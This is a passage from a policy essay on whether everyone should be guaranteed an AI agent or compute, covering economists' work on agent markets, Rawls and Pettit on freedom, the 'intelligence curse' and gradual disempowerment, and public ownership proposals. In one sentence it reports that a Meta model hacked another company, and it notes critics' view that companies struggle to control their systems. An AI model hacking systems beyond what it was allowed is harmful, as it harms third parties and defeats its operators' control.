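Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) also start from Coase in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research that discusses access among many other questions. The five economists argue that people will use an agent only where it makes better decisions than they would, or where it saves them a lot of effort and its decisions are about as good or slightly worse. They expect agents to catch on first in markets where people already hire human agents or rely on large matching platforms, such as housing and jobs. In these markets one side often has far more practice than the other. A family may buy a home once a decade from people who sell homes every day, and an agent that draws on millions of past transactions could make up for some of the family's inexperience.

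How well an agent can represent people depends on how easily they can say what they want. A home seller can easily ask for a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer may want morning light and a nearby park without having put that into words. Rusak, Manning and Horton, three of the five economists, tested a fairly easy case. They asked workers on Prolific, a site for paid research participants, to describe the kinds of task they like, and a language model then ranked tasks on their behalf. The model ranked large sets of tasks more accurately than people ranked smaller sets. This is encouraging for Krier's mechanism, which needs agents to know their users' preferences in detail, though choosing between paid surveys is very different from putting a price on a child's health.

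The chapter distinguishes two kinds of agent by who supplies them. A bring-your-own agent works for the user across many sites and carries her instructions and data between them. A "bowling-shoe" agent comes from the platform she is visiting, as rented shoes come from the bowling alley. It is convenient and has access to the platform's own data, but it may steer her toward whatever suits the platform. Platforms could slow down outside agents or eventually shut them out. A tenant with a good agent of her own might then still have to negotiate through the letting site's agent.

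Agents should generally be cheap, because software costs almost nothing to copy. Shahidi and colleagues expect free agents funded by advertising, or free versions with limits and paid versions without. But they note that an agent for a high-stakes transaction could be expensive if agents perform better with more compute. Even without a public guarantee, the market would probably provide everyone with a basic agent, but the people who most needed a better one, such as those in a dispute over their home, would have to pay for it. This suggests that a public scheme should fund independent agents and extra capacity for serious disputes, and leave everyday shopping to the market.

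Cheap agents also create new problems. Job applications have become so easy to write that some employers receive several times as many as before, which makes it harder to pick the right person. If every tenant's agent challenges every rent increase, tribunal hearings will take longer too, and the obvious remedy is a fee, which would deter poor tenants first. Agents would also make it easy for one person to pose as many. A coalition of 10,000 residents would need proof that each agent represents a different person, or the factory could enroll invented residents to accept a low price. Shahidi and colleagues discuss using digital identity documents and iris scans for this purpose, and note that such proof-of-personhood systems would need mass adoption to make a real difference.

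The economists don't assume that consumers will get the savings. Price differences between sellers persisted after the internet arrived, though many of their colleagues had predicted it would eliminate them, partly because sellers found new ways to make prices hard to compare. Consumers have the best prospects in markets where firms profit from customers' mistakes. For example, people choose the wrong mobile phone contracts because they misjudge how much they will use them, a mistake a competent agent wouldn't make.

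Agents might also make it practical to use market designs that economists have long admired. In the deferred acceptance method, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, each job seeker applies to her first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. Once the applications stop, no job seeker and employer would both prefer each other to their final matches. The method requires everyone to rank many options, which people rarely have the patience to do but agents could do easily. Shahidi and colleagues regard it as an empirical question whether all this leaves people better off overall.

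### What every citizen might be owed

Sharp and colleagues argue for a similar guarantee on grounds of justice. Under universal basic agency, access to an AI agent counts as a primary good, the philosopher John Rawls's term for what free and equal citizens need whatever else they want from life, such as basic liberties, opportunities and income. An agent could qualify because it helps with almost any aim. Every citizen would therefore have a claim to one of sufficient quality.

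The paper divides inequality in agents into availability, quality and quantity. Availability depends on whether the tenant can afford an agent and whether it works well in her language, as well as whether it is sold in her country. Quality includes reasoning ability, speed, reliability, access to outside systems and disposition. (An aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service.) Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and access to outside systems to matter most, and an agent can have one without the other. As reasoning gets cheaper, the tenant's agent may understand her case as well as the landlord's agents do, but if it can't reach the court's filing system or the landlord's repair records, it can only advise her. Quantity means the number of agents a person can run. Several mediocre agents can sometimes outperform a single better one, so somebody who can afford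 many agents may not need the best model.

Guaranteeing everyone an agent of sufficient quality would make agents available to all and set a minimum quality, but it would do little about differences in how many agents each person has. Sharp and colleagues note that societies already tolerate large differences in access to good lawyers and financial advisers. They ask whether agents call for a stricter standard because one user can run many of them, but they don't claim to know what a fair distribution would be.

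In politics, Rawls's own theory suggests that they do. He thought citizens with similar talents and motivation should have roughly equal chances of influencing the government, whatever their wealth. If a company can use a hundred thousand agents to flood a public consultation, one adequate agent per citizen would not meet that standard. Krier's idea of extra support for democratic functions comes closer, though it would also need some limit on what the company can do. Sharp and colleagues are wary of such limits because caps on the power of agents could hold back innovation.

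A related argument rests on human rights. The Universal Declaration of 1948 gives everyone the right to share in "scientific advancement and its benefits". *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses this right as one of five grounds for the view that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. The paper contrasts an invention that was kept secret with one that was shared. A family of London barber-surgeons developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while mothers and babies died elsewhere for lack of them. Volvo, whose engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, let other manufacturers use it without paying royalties.

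The human rights argument is strongest where people need a technology to secure basic goods such as health or education. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't think most uses of AI meet this test yet, but they expect basic rights to expand as technology makes more possible. They also accept that the claim no longer applies once basic needs are met. Some of their other arguments still apply beyond that point, such as the argument that people's prospects shouldn't depend so heavily on where they were born.

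But all five arguments support a claim to benefit, which the paper distinguishes from a right to a say in how people govern the technology. A government could honour that claim with free medicines or a cheque. A guaranteed minimum of power needs a different argument, that wide access might stop some people from imposing their will on others, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list but don't develop. Their seat belt example suggests why this argument needs separate treatment. A seat belt protects a driver equally well if other people have better ones, but the value of the tenant's agent in a dispute may depend on what the landlord is using.

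### What OpenAI and Meta promise

Some of the companies that would supply the agents have taken up the idea. Altman describes a choice between a few companies holding power and people holding it, and writes that OpenAI's goal is to put truly general AI in as many hands as possible. He adds that access is not enough, and that democratic processes, not the labs, should settle key decisions about AI. He does not say which decisions he means or how a vote would bind OpenAI.

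Mark Zuckerberg presents a personal agent as an alternative to living on handouts. In *Personal Superintelligence*, an essay published in July 2025, he promises that Meta will bring everyone a superhuman AI that helps them with their own goals. He writes that others in the industry want to automate all valuable work centrally and have humanity live on "a dole of its output". Most of the goals he mentions are private, such as making things, having adventures and being a better friend, and he doesn't discuss bargaining with an employer or a landlord.

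His next essay, *The Future is for Everyone* (Meta, August 2026), focuses far more on power. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, counted 23 uses of the phrase "balance of power" in it. Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, justice would be fairer than it is today, when the two sides often differ in skill and resources. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity and business, and concludes that giving superintelligence to everyone is the best way to keep anyone from dominating.

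This argument gives some support to wide access, since tenants today often have no lawyer. But it assumes that everyone's lawyer is equally good, and Zuckerberg's plans make that unlikely. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and sell additional compute through an auction, which he says will direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. An auction measures value by what people are willing to pay, so if the tenant and her landlord both want more compute on the day before a hearing, the landlord can bid more.

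Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg argues that criminals with AI won't overwhelm the police and the army because the defenders will have more compute, which will let them get much more intelligence out of the same models, and will sometimes have better models too. If so, giving everybody the same model doesn't give everybody the same power. Landlords with more compute would have the same advantage as the police.

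Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has AI, even though companies still struggle to control the systems they build, and that he doesn't explain how a balance of power would deal with an engineered pandemic. The column also notes that his policy proposals match Meta's commercial interests. (Its writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor.) Krier agrees with the critics about the pandemic. Nobody can bargain with someone who intends to release a pathogen, so he leaves such cases to the state, which would have to forbid some uses of agents. A guaranteed agent would therefore always come with restrictions, and somebody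 would have to decide how far they go.

Wide access could also make many people dependent on one company. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman's choice between a few companies and the people omits a third possibility, a variety of competing providers. Because he concentrates on access, OpenAI can remain a central provider and still present itself as promoting decentralisation. SiliconANGLE reports that the company released two open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its most powerful ones closed. If a billion people relied on OpenAI for their agents, the company could change the terms for all of them at once, even though each person could do more than before.

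Krier expects competition to prevent this because customers will leave an agent that serves its maker better than its user. He argues that switching is getting easier and that many firms can now adapt models to their own purposes. This is plausible for an agent that books flights, but less so for one that has spent five years learning what its user wants, unless the user can transfer what it has learned to a rival. Shahidi and colleagues add that if successful agent companies need their own foundation models (the large general models on which agents run), the market for agents will probably be as concentrated as the market for those models.

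Altman writes that he can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to give up some of its users' empowerment for more resilience, meaning society's protection against dangers such as engineered pathogens and cyberattacks. He promises to be open about when and why the company's principles change, but he does not offer users a vote on those changes.

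## The objection that a minimum leaves people dependent

A person whose AI agent runs in a company's data centre can do more than before, but only as long as the company and the government allow it. Some sceptics think this dependence defeats the purpose of a guaranteed minimum, because they doubt that companies and governments would keep providing it to people they no longer needed. Others object that people who depend on somebody else's goodwill aren't free, even if the goodwill lasts.

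### Rulers who no longer need the public

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to build schools, roads and honest courts, because productive citizens bring in more revenue. A government that lives on oil has much less reason to bother. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because people can threaten those in power with votes or revolt.
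2. Once AI does nearly all the work, people will bring in hardly any taxes or profits.
3. AI will also make revolt easier to detect and suppress, and will replace many of the officials and soldiers on whom rulers now depend.
4. In the long run organisations follow their incentives, because competitors overtake those that don't.
5. Governments and companies will therefore stop investing in people.

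Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state has some reason to develop other industries because oil runs out, and it still needs people to run its ministries and army. Drago and Laine don't think a basic income solves the problem, because a country that taxes its AI companies to pay for one could fall behind countries that don't.

Drago and Laine take one of their comparisons from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades from the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share resource income when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler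 who gives way under threat can later take back what he conceded, and that with AI he could spot the next threat before it grew.

Norway escaped the problem, but it was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research in which most countries became less democratic after an oil discovery, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This gives today's democracies some hope and a reason to strengthen their institutions early.

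Political scientists also disagree about whether oil causes bad government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over a much longer period than most earlier researchers and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the tendency appeared only after governments took over the oil revenue from foreign companies, mostly in the 1970s. If they are right, the comparison with AI depends on who collects the money. A government that owned the data centres would resemble an oil state more closely than one that had to tax their owners, though in the second case the owners would have the leverage.

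*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on anyone seeking power. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because institutions have always needed human workers. Soldiers can refuse an order, officials use their judgement, and tax collection depends on most people paying without resistance. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this influence because we have never seen a society without it. If AI systems took over these jobs, elections might continue but have less and less effect on what the state did.

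People could lose influence in this way and still live well. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for cases where people keep a good income, perhaps from the state, while AI systems direct a growing share of the economy. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, even though machine thinking and entertainment may be very cheap. In that case, universal basic compute would guarantee people something already abundant, and a tenant with an excellent AI agent could still be unable to afford a home.

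Kulveit and colleagues also warn that state payments would give the state leverage over the people who receive them. A state-funded agent would too. Today the tenant depends on an employer for her wages, and to challenge a benefits decision she might go to a legal-aid lawyer, whom the state pays but doesn't instruct. If one ministry paid her income and ran her agent, she would have to rely on that ministry for help in contesting its decisions.

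### What these sceptics would do instead

Neither work rejects an agent for everyone. Drago and Laine want to protect the world against AI-enabled disasters so that governments have less reason to centralise the technology. In the meantime, they want to spread it as widely as possible. They hope for powerful chips in every home, cheap open-weight models and agents that follow the wishes of individual users. They also want campaign finance reform, faster courts and a ban on AI systems owning assets. Drago has since co-founded the company Workshop Labs, and the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) covers its privacy-preserving approach.

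Part of Drago and Laine's plan tries to restore the leverage that people would otherwise lose. Each person would earn money through an agent that uses her judgement, taste and local knowledge, and the state would tax her income instead of the agent's activity. The state would then have a reason to want her to prosper. But this works only if she contributes something the agent can't supply. If she only presses "approve", the state could tax the agent directly and lose nothing by leaving her out. Drago and Laine accept that no technology will keep people economically useful forever, but they hope people will stay useful long enough for many of them to acquire a stake in the AI economy.

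Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on what AI systems may own and decide, taxes on AI revenue, faster democratic processes, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They regard the limits mostly as stopgaps, since a country that adopts them may lose out to one that doesn't. They also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process. Personal agents are one of many measures they suggest, and they would presumably not consider agents sufficient alone.

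One reply to both works is that rich countries already support many people who don't work, as Trammell and Ho pointed out. But that is weaker evidence about a country where hardly anybody works, because today's pensioners have children who pay taxes, and most of the workers who support them expect to be old one day.

Another reply questions the forecast itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and observes that they combine gradual disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. That combination needs defending, because if millions of people lose their jobs while they can still vote and strike, they may well interrupt the progress. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition between companies and between countries makes restraint hard to sustain. This is a reason to expect pressure to continue,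 but it doesn't establish how quickly people would lose influence or whether they would respond in time.

### A promise that costs nothing to break

Even if people demand a guaranteed minimum while they still have the power to insist on it, they may not be able to hold anyone to it later.

Krier's hopes for bargaining between agents rest on Coase's idea that people will find deals that benefit both sides when deals are easy to make. The political Coase theorem extends this idea to governments. It would imply that a society adopts whatever policy creates the most wealth, no matter who is in power, because the winners can compensate the losers. Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) argues that this fails because of a commitment problem. Courts can enforce contracts between companies, but no outside authority can force those who control the state to keep their promises.

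Suppose a government controls all the AI in its country and wants to automate the whole economy. In the first period, it still needs people to build and run the machines, so they can block the plan by refusing to work. If the plan goes ahead, the government won't need them in the second period. To win their consent, it promises everyone a compute allowance worth $60,000 in the second period. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars per person.

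| | People today | People tomorrow | Government today | Government tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People block the plan | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Plan goes ahead, government keeps its promise | 40 | 60 | 60 | 140 |
| Plan goes ahead, government breaks its promise | 40 | 0 | 60 | 200 |

If the government keeps its promise, people end up with 100 over the two periods instead of 80, and the government ends up with 200 instead of 120. Both sides should want this deal. But tomorrow the government can cancel the allowance without losing anything and keep another 60. People can see this today and expect to end up with 40, so they block the plan, and both sides end up poorer than they could have been. The government would gain if it could bind itself to its promise.

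The government could try paying people more today. But a government that can cancel an allowance tomorrow can probably also confiscate whatever people saved or bought with the money, including chips and shares. The fact that real politics goes on for more than two periods doesn't help much either. A government may keep a promise this year because it wants people's cooperation next year, but the worry is that it will no longer need their cooperation.

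The promise holds if the government would lose at least 60 by breaking it. The loss could come from a fine, an election defeat or widespread sabotage. If there is only an even chance that the government suffers this loss, the loss has to be at least 120. The government can be much more powerful than the public, as long as people can do enough damage to make breaking the promise unprofitable.

But an allowance that gives people real power may be harder to protect than an income. Suppose people use their agents to win cases against the government and expose corrupt contracts, and this costs the government a further 30. Cancelling the allowance would then save it 90, so the penalty for cancelling would have to be at least 90 to deter it. A government might fund agents for decades if they only plan holidays, but look for reasons to cut the funding if they examine its accounts.

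### What could hold the promise in place

Giving people power can itself help guarantee that they keep a minimum. Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson have argued that nineteenth-century European elites facing unrest extended the vote because people wouldn't believe a promise of redistribution. Elites might break the promise once the unrest passed, but a vote was much harder to take back. This is perhaps the best argument for guaranteeing a minimum of power rather than an income, since people could use the power to defend their other gains.

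*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory study, gives the idea some support. Participants reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if they had to redistribute political power to use them. But in a laboratory the experimenter enforces the rules, and the problem is hard in politics because there is no such enforcer.

A constitutional right to compute or an agent would make the minimum slower and more embarrassing to cut. Drago and Laine propose something similar for basic needs. But a right can remain in the constitution while people receive very little. South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right of access to adequate housing, and in 2000 Irene Grootboom and her neighbours, who had been living in shacks, won a case in the Constitutional Court. The court ordered the state to devise a reasonable programme for people in desperate need, but it didn't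 order a house for her, and she died in 2008 without one. Officials would have even more room to interpret a right to an "adequate" agent, because what counts as adequate in AI changes every few months.

Courts also depend on people who carry out their orders. Today, civil servants may refuse to go along with a minister who ignores a ruling. If software runs the department, the judge may have to rely on the minister to change its instructions. Drago and Laine worry that a government using AI could also act much faster than courts and legislatures can respond, and do the damage before a court rules on it.

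Competition could protect users from a company that breaks its promise, because they could switch to a rival, as Krier expects. This protection is weakest for people who don't pay, because a company that loses money on free users may prefer that they leave. It also fails if all the suppliers rent the same few data centres, or if the government that wants to cut the minimum also licenses the suppliers.

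That leaves what people can do themselves. They can strike while anyone still needs their work, and after that they can still withhold rent, boycott companies, block roads, leak documents and vote. Most of these need large numbers of people and some organisation. Agents might help with the organising, but an agent running on somebody else's computer would be of little use against that computer's owner, who could suspend it as soon as a protest began.

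### Free only by permission

According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, people might still be unfree even if the government and the companies keep their promises, supply everybody with a good agent, never interfere, and mean well.

Pettit defends republicanism, a political tradition that goes back to ancient Rome and centers on opposition to domination. A person is dominated when someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, whether or not that power is used. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her say what she likes at election time. She speaks only because the employer permits it. Prospect's *Just freedom* recounts another of his examples, Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband never refuses her anything, though he could whenever he wished.

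A prisoner doesn't become free by learning to like prison, so freedom can't just mean getting what you want. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin concluded that freedom requires every option, or door, to be open, including those you don't intend to use. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who could close any door at will. If you get through only because he is in a good mood, he controls where you go. By this reasoning, someone with a guaranteed agent is unfree if a supplier or minister can withdraw it at will, even if she never finds out that they could.

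This is less demanding than it may sound. Almost anybody could hurt us in some way, but Pettit asks only for adequate and equal security in the basic liberties, not absolute protection. The basic liberties are the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and making contracts. Security is adequate if it passes his eyeball test, which requires that people can look one another in the eye without having good reason to fear or flatter anyone because of that person's power to interfere. Law provides most of this security, but social norms and the risk of disgrace can provide some of it.

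The tenant could pass this test with her landlord, even if he were far richer and had better agents, provided that he couldn't evict her without a good reason, a tribunal would hear her quickly, and her agent could prepare her case. She would also have to pass it with the company that supplies her agent, and there her position may be worse. If she avoids criticising the company because she can't manage without its product, it has the kind of power over her that her landlord used to have.

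Pettit notes that the basic liberties vary with technology and culture. If people come to need an agent to sign a lease or deal with the tax office, freedom may require a dependable one. Republicans therefore have a reason to support a guaranteed agent, but they would care a great deal about the terms. A person could be free if she held her tokens as a legal right she could enforce in court, but dominated if she received the same number as a gift.

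Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, sees a contradiction in Pettit's position, because a people with enough power to resist their government could also dominate any individual. This applies to coalitions of agents too. A tenants' union that can force concessions from a large landlord could also make life miserable for a neighbour who refuses to join its rent strike. A guaranteed minimum of power would have to protect her from the union as well, which requires courts that neither side controls.

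### How much power is enough

People have always lived beside institutions far stronger than themselves. Many tenants have lived fairly secure lives even though they could never outspend a large company or defeat the police. People can also successfully challenge a government without matching its force. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, which had an army and a vast secret police. The security forces held back, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later.

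Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the Leipzig march succeeded because human beings had to decide whether to shoot, and that automated security forces might not hesitate. The example still supports the view that equality is unnecessary, but it also suggests that people's power came largely from the state's reliance on humans to use force. AI could remove that source of power, and an agent on everybody's phone would not replace it.

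In the two-period example, people only had to reach a threshold, and it made no difference how much more the government had. Politics is often different, because people compete for something limited, such as a legislator's time.

John Rawls made this point about political liberties. He demanded roughly equal chances of political influence to secure the "fair value" of these liberties, and he made this demand for no others. He reasoned that public political life has limited space, so people with more means can crowd out those with less. A rich person's political spending may make a poor person's letter to a minister less useful, whereas his freedom of religion doesn't reduce the value of hers.

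Suppose a housing committee has time to read 500 submissions and picks them at random. Tenants send 400 and an association of landlords sends 1,600, so the committee reads about 100 from tenants. If better agents let both sides write ten times as many, the committee still reads about 100 from tenants, so having much more AI doesn't change either side's influence.

A minimum would help if it brought in people who had never sent a submission, or if the committee heard one representative from each side instead of counting submissions. Rawls favoured public funding of elections, limits on political contributions and widely spread ownership of property. The first two reduce what money can buy in politics, which a guaranteed agent can't do on its own.

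Pettit requires less than some other philosophers do. His paper replies to Niko Kolodny, who argues that the proper objection is to being another person's inferior, and that having less power than others can be enough to make someone inferior. On that view, a large gap in power is a problem even if the weaker person is safe. A guaranteed minimum of power could satisfy Pettit if the law protected it strongly enough. Satisfying Kolodny or, in politics, Rawls would be much harder.

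### Whether agents make political organising easier

The most hopeful reply to the sceptics is that agents could restore some of the leverage that people lose at work. Organising is tedious because somebody has to find the people affected, explain the issue, arrange a time, take notes and chase those who forget. Lazar (2025) suggests that agents could guide people through complicated procedures, detect attempts to manipulate them, and mobilise them against overreach by companies or governments. He adds that this depends on democratic states supporting open and decentralised access to the best models.

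There is some evidence that AI can help people agree on what to ask for. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues had small groups in Britain discuss divisive political questions. A language model read each member's opinion, drafted a statement for the whole group, and revised it after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. This would be useful to a tenants' association that can't afford a mediator. But the researchers recruited and paid the participants, so the study provides little evidence about whether AI can get people to turn up, or get a landlord to listen to them.

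The evidence from public consultations is less encouraging. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them in support of repeal, and one college student generated 7.7 million against it. Both used fairly crude software, so many of the comments were easy to recognise as copies.

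Language models remove that weakness. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used one to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. He submitted them through a federal website, where they made up more than half of all the comments. When he later asked people to tell the model's comments from human ones, they did no better than chance. Weiss then withdrew his comments.

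Advocacy firms now sell this kind of help. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area had received more than 20,000 emails opposing rules to reduce pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters, sent through CiviClick, a platform that advertises its use of AI. The regulator's board rejected the rules in June 2025. When staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three replied that they hadn't written. It is not known whether the emails decided the vote. Some surely came from people who opposed the rules, but a board member reading them couldn't tell how many.

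Floods of agent-written letters hurt genuine campaigns even when officials aren't fooled. A letter used to be weak evidence that somebody cared enough to spend an evening writing it. Once agents can write a thousand letters a minute, a sensible official will give all letters less weight, including sincere ones from tenants. Proof-of-personhood checks would stop letters from invented citizens, but they could also require people to identify themselves to the government they are criticising.

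Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, object that much of the research on using AI to improve democracy relies on strong and often unstated assumptions about how democracy works. Han's earlier research on American civic associations suggests that it is too simple to assume people already have their opinions and somebody only needs to collect them. Besides sending out requests for signatures, the most active local chapters brought members together, gave them responsibility and trained them to lead. An agent can find a room and remind members of the date, but if it also attends the meeting for them, they may never learn to trust one another. Lazar similarly thinks citizens can't hand over setting the agenda, forming a common will or making the final choice without losing what makes these activities worthwhile.

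Agents are therefore likely to help most when they prepare people for something that only people can do. Forty tenants who decide to withhold their rent still have to take the risk themselves, and the landlord can see in his bank account that the rent is missing. Their agents could find the other households with leaks, explain the legal risks and record who has paid into the strike fund, but sending a thousand extra emails would add very little.

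## Collective ownership and public provision

Tenants whose agents help them organise still depend on the companies that run those agents. If a company raises its prices or bans users from organising rent strikes with its agents, a user can complain or leave, but only the owners and the government can make the company reverse its decision. Supporters of collective ownership therefore want the public to own or govern AI providers. They argue that a person guaranteed an hour of agent time a day still gets only what the owners choose to supply, and needs a say over the company to help decide what everybody gets.

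A public fund can hold shares in AI companies, citizens can hold the shares themselves, or a public body or cooperative can run its own chips and models. Any of these could give people money or cheap AI, but whether they also give people power depends largely on who can vote. A person with non-voting shares has an income that rises and falls with profits, but no more say over the company than someone on a basic income.

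### OpenAI's public wealth fund

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), which the company calls a starting point for discussion, proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. Most Americans own few shares or none, and the richest tenth own 93% of the total. The magazine editor Nathan Gardels quotes the proposal's main passages in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

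The passage on the fund covers investments and returns but not shareholder votes. It also leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out where the money would come from. Gardels points to another of Altman's proposals, which would tax companies above a certain size at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund kept every share, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after 27. It could eventually become a powerful owner, provided the shares carried votes and somebody cast them on the public's behalf.

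The paper also treats access to AI as a basic condition of taking part in the economy, which The Decoder's summary puts on a par with literacy or electricity. OpenAI wants everyone to have useful, affordable and private AI that expands what they can do, but it doesn't mean access to the best systems. It expects that some more capable systems may need tighter control for safety. The company took the same position in August 2025 in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*, which calls for a strong baseline for everyone.

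Yet the paper also says AI should give people "real influence at work, in markets, and through democratic processes", and a baseline may not be enough for that. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy*, addressed to G20 ministers, warns that AI could deepen incumbents' advantages if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents. The tenant is at a disadvantage in her dispute if her landlord can afford a model that she can't, but not if OpenAI withholds that model from everyone for safety.

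In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5% of the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary. OpenAI hoped other AI companies would do the same, but according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*, Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would. The terms of the stake would matter as much as its size. When the government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A stake in OpenAI on similar terms would give the public a financial interest in the company but almost no say in how it is run.

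### Half the stock, with votes

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, with voting rights. The bill he introduced in June 2026, described in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, would make these companies pay a one-time 50% tax in stock. The resulting fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations, and a 5% annual payout would give each American just over $1,000.

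The tax journalist Maureen Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI, including those that run data centres or make advanced robots. A company such as Google would have 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest of the company, and the two could not share directors.

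A commission of seven would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission could block decisions it thought harmful and push for better ones. Prokerala's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) adds that the government would be represented on company boards. The tenant, if she were American, would get about $1,000 a year but no direct vote on what the commission did. She could influence it indirectly by voting for the president and two senators who help choose its members, but AI would be one of many issues she cares about in those elections.

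With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority, but it would need at least one ally to pass one. At some companies, half the stock might carry far fewer than half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, owns less than a fifth of Meta's shares but controls most of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Tom's Hardware describes the bill as seeking half of the voting shares, which would give the commission much more influence at Meta than half of the ordinary stock would.

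Paying the dividend could also reduce the public's voting power. Large AI companies generally pay their shareholders far less than 5% of their market value each year, and some pay nothing. If the fund sold shares to cover the whole payout, its 50% stake would fall to about 30% in ten years. It could avoid this by using its votes to make the companies pay out more, or by giving people less.

The commission would also face conflicting priorities. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but if doing so cut the fund's value by $1 trillion, each person's payment would fall by about $150 a year. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The government would lose no money of its own, since it would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the dividend would lose income. Some of them would probably vote for candidates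 who promised to speed AI up again.

Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) reports that 70% of Americans support making AI companies share stock with a public fund. But Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, as they do until January 2027. If it became law, companies or shareholders could challenge the stock transfer as unconstitutional.

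### Shares for each citizen

Universal basic capital would give people shares of their own. Trammell and Ho rank it against a basic income and a public fund by how much control each gives citizens over capital. With a basic income, citizens influence companies only through the governments they elect. A public fund also has a shareholder's votes, which it keeps even if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital lets citizens cast those votes without going through the state. But Trammell and Ho caution that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might in some ways give people more control than individually held shares would.

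Turnout is one reason citizens could have more power through a single fund than as individual shareholders. Small shareholders in the United States usually vote about 30% of their shares, while large institutions vote nearly all of theirs. Suppose citizens individually hold half the votes in an AI company and other investors hold the rest. If citizens vote 30% of their shares and the other investors vote 90%, citizens cast 15% of the company's total votes and the others cast 45%. The citizens would lose even if all those who voted agreed. A single fund with the same half would win by 50 to 45.

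Personal agents could raise shareholder turnout by reading company proposals and voting as their users wished, but there would be a conflict of interest if the company had also supplied the agents. Many citizens might never get a vote, however. Axios mentions that OpenAI's shares could go into Trump accounts, the new tax-favoured investment accounts for American children. These accounts invest in index funds, and the fund managers normally vote the shares, so a child could own a small part of OpenAI and have no say in how it is run.

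Even a large investor may achieve little with a small stake. In November 2025 Norway's wealth fund, which owned about 1% of Tesla, voted against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion. More than three quarters of the votes were in favor.

### What the model of inequality shows

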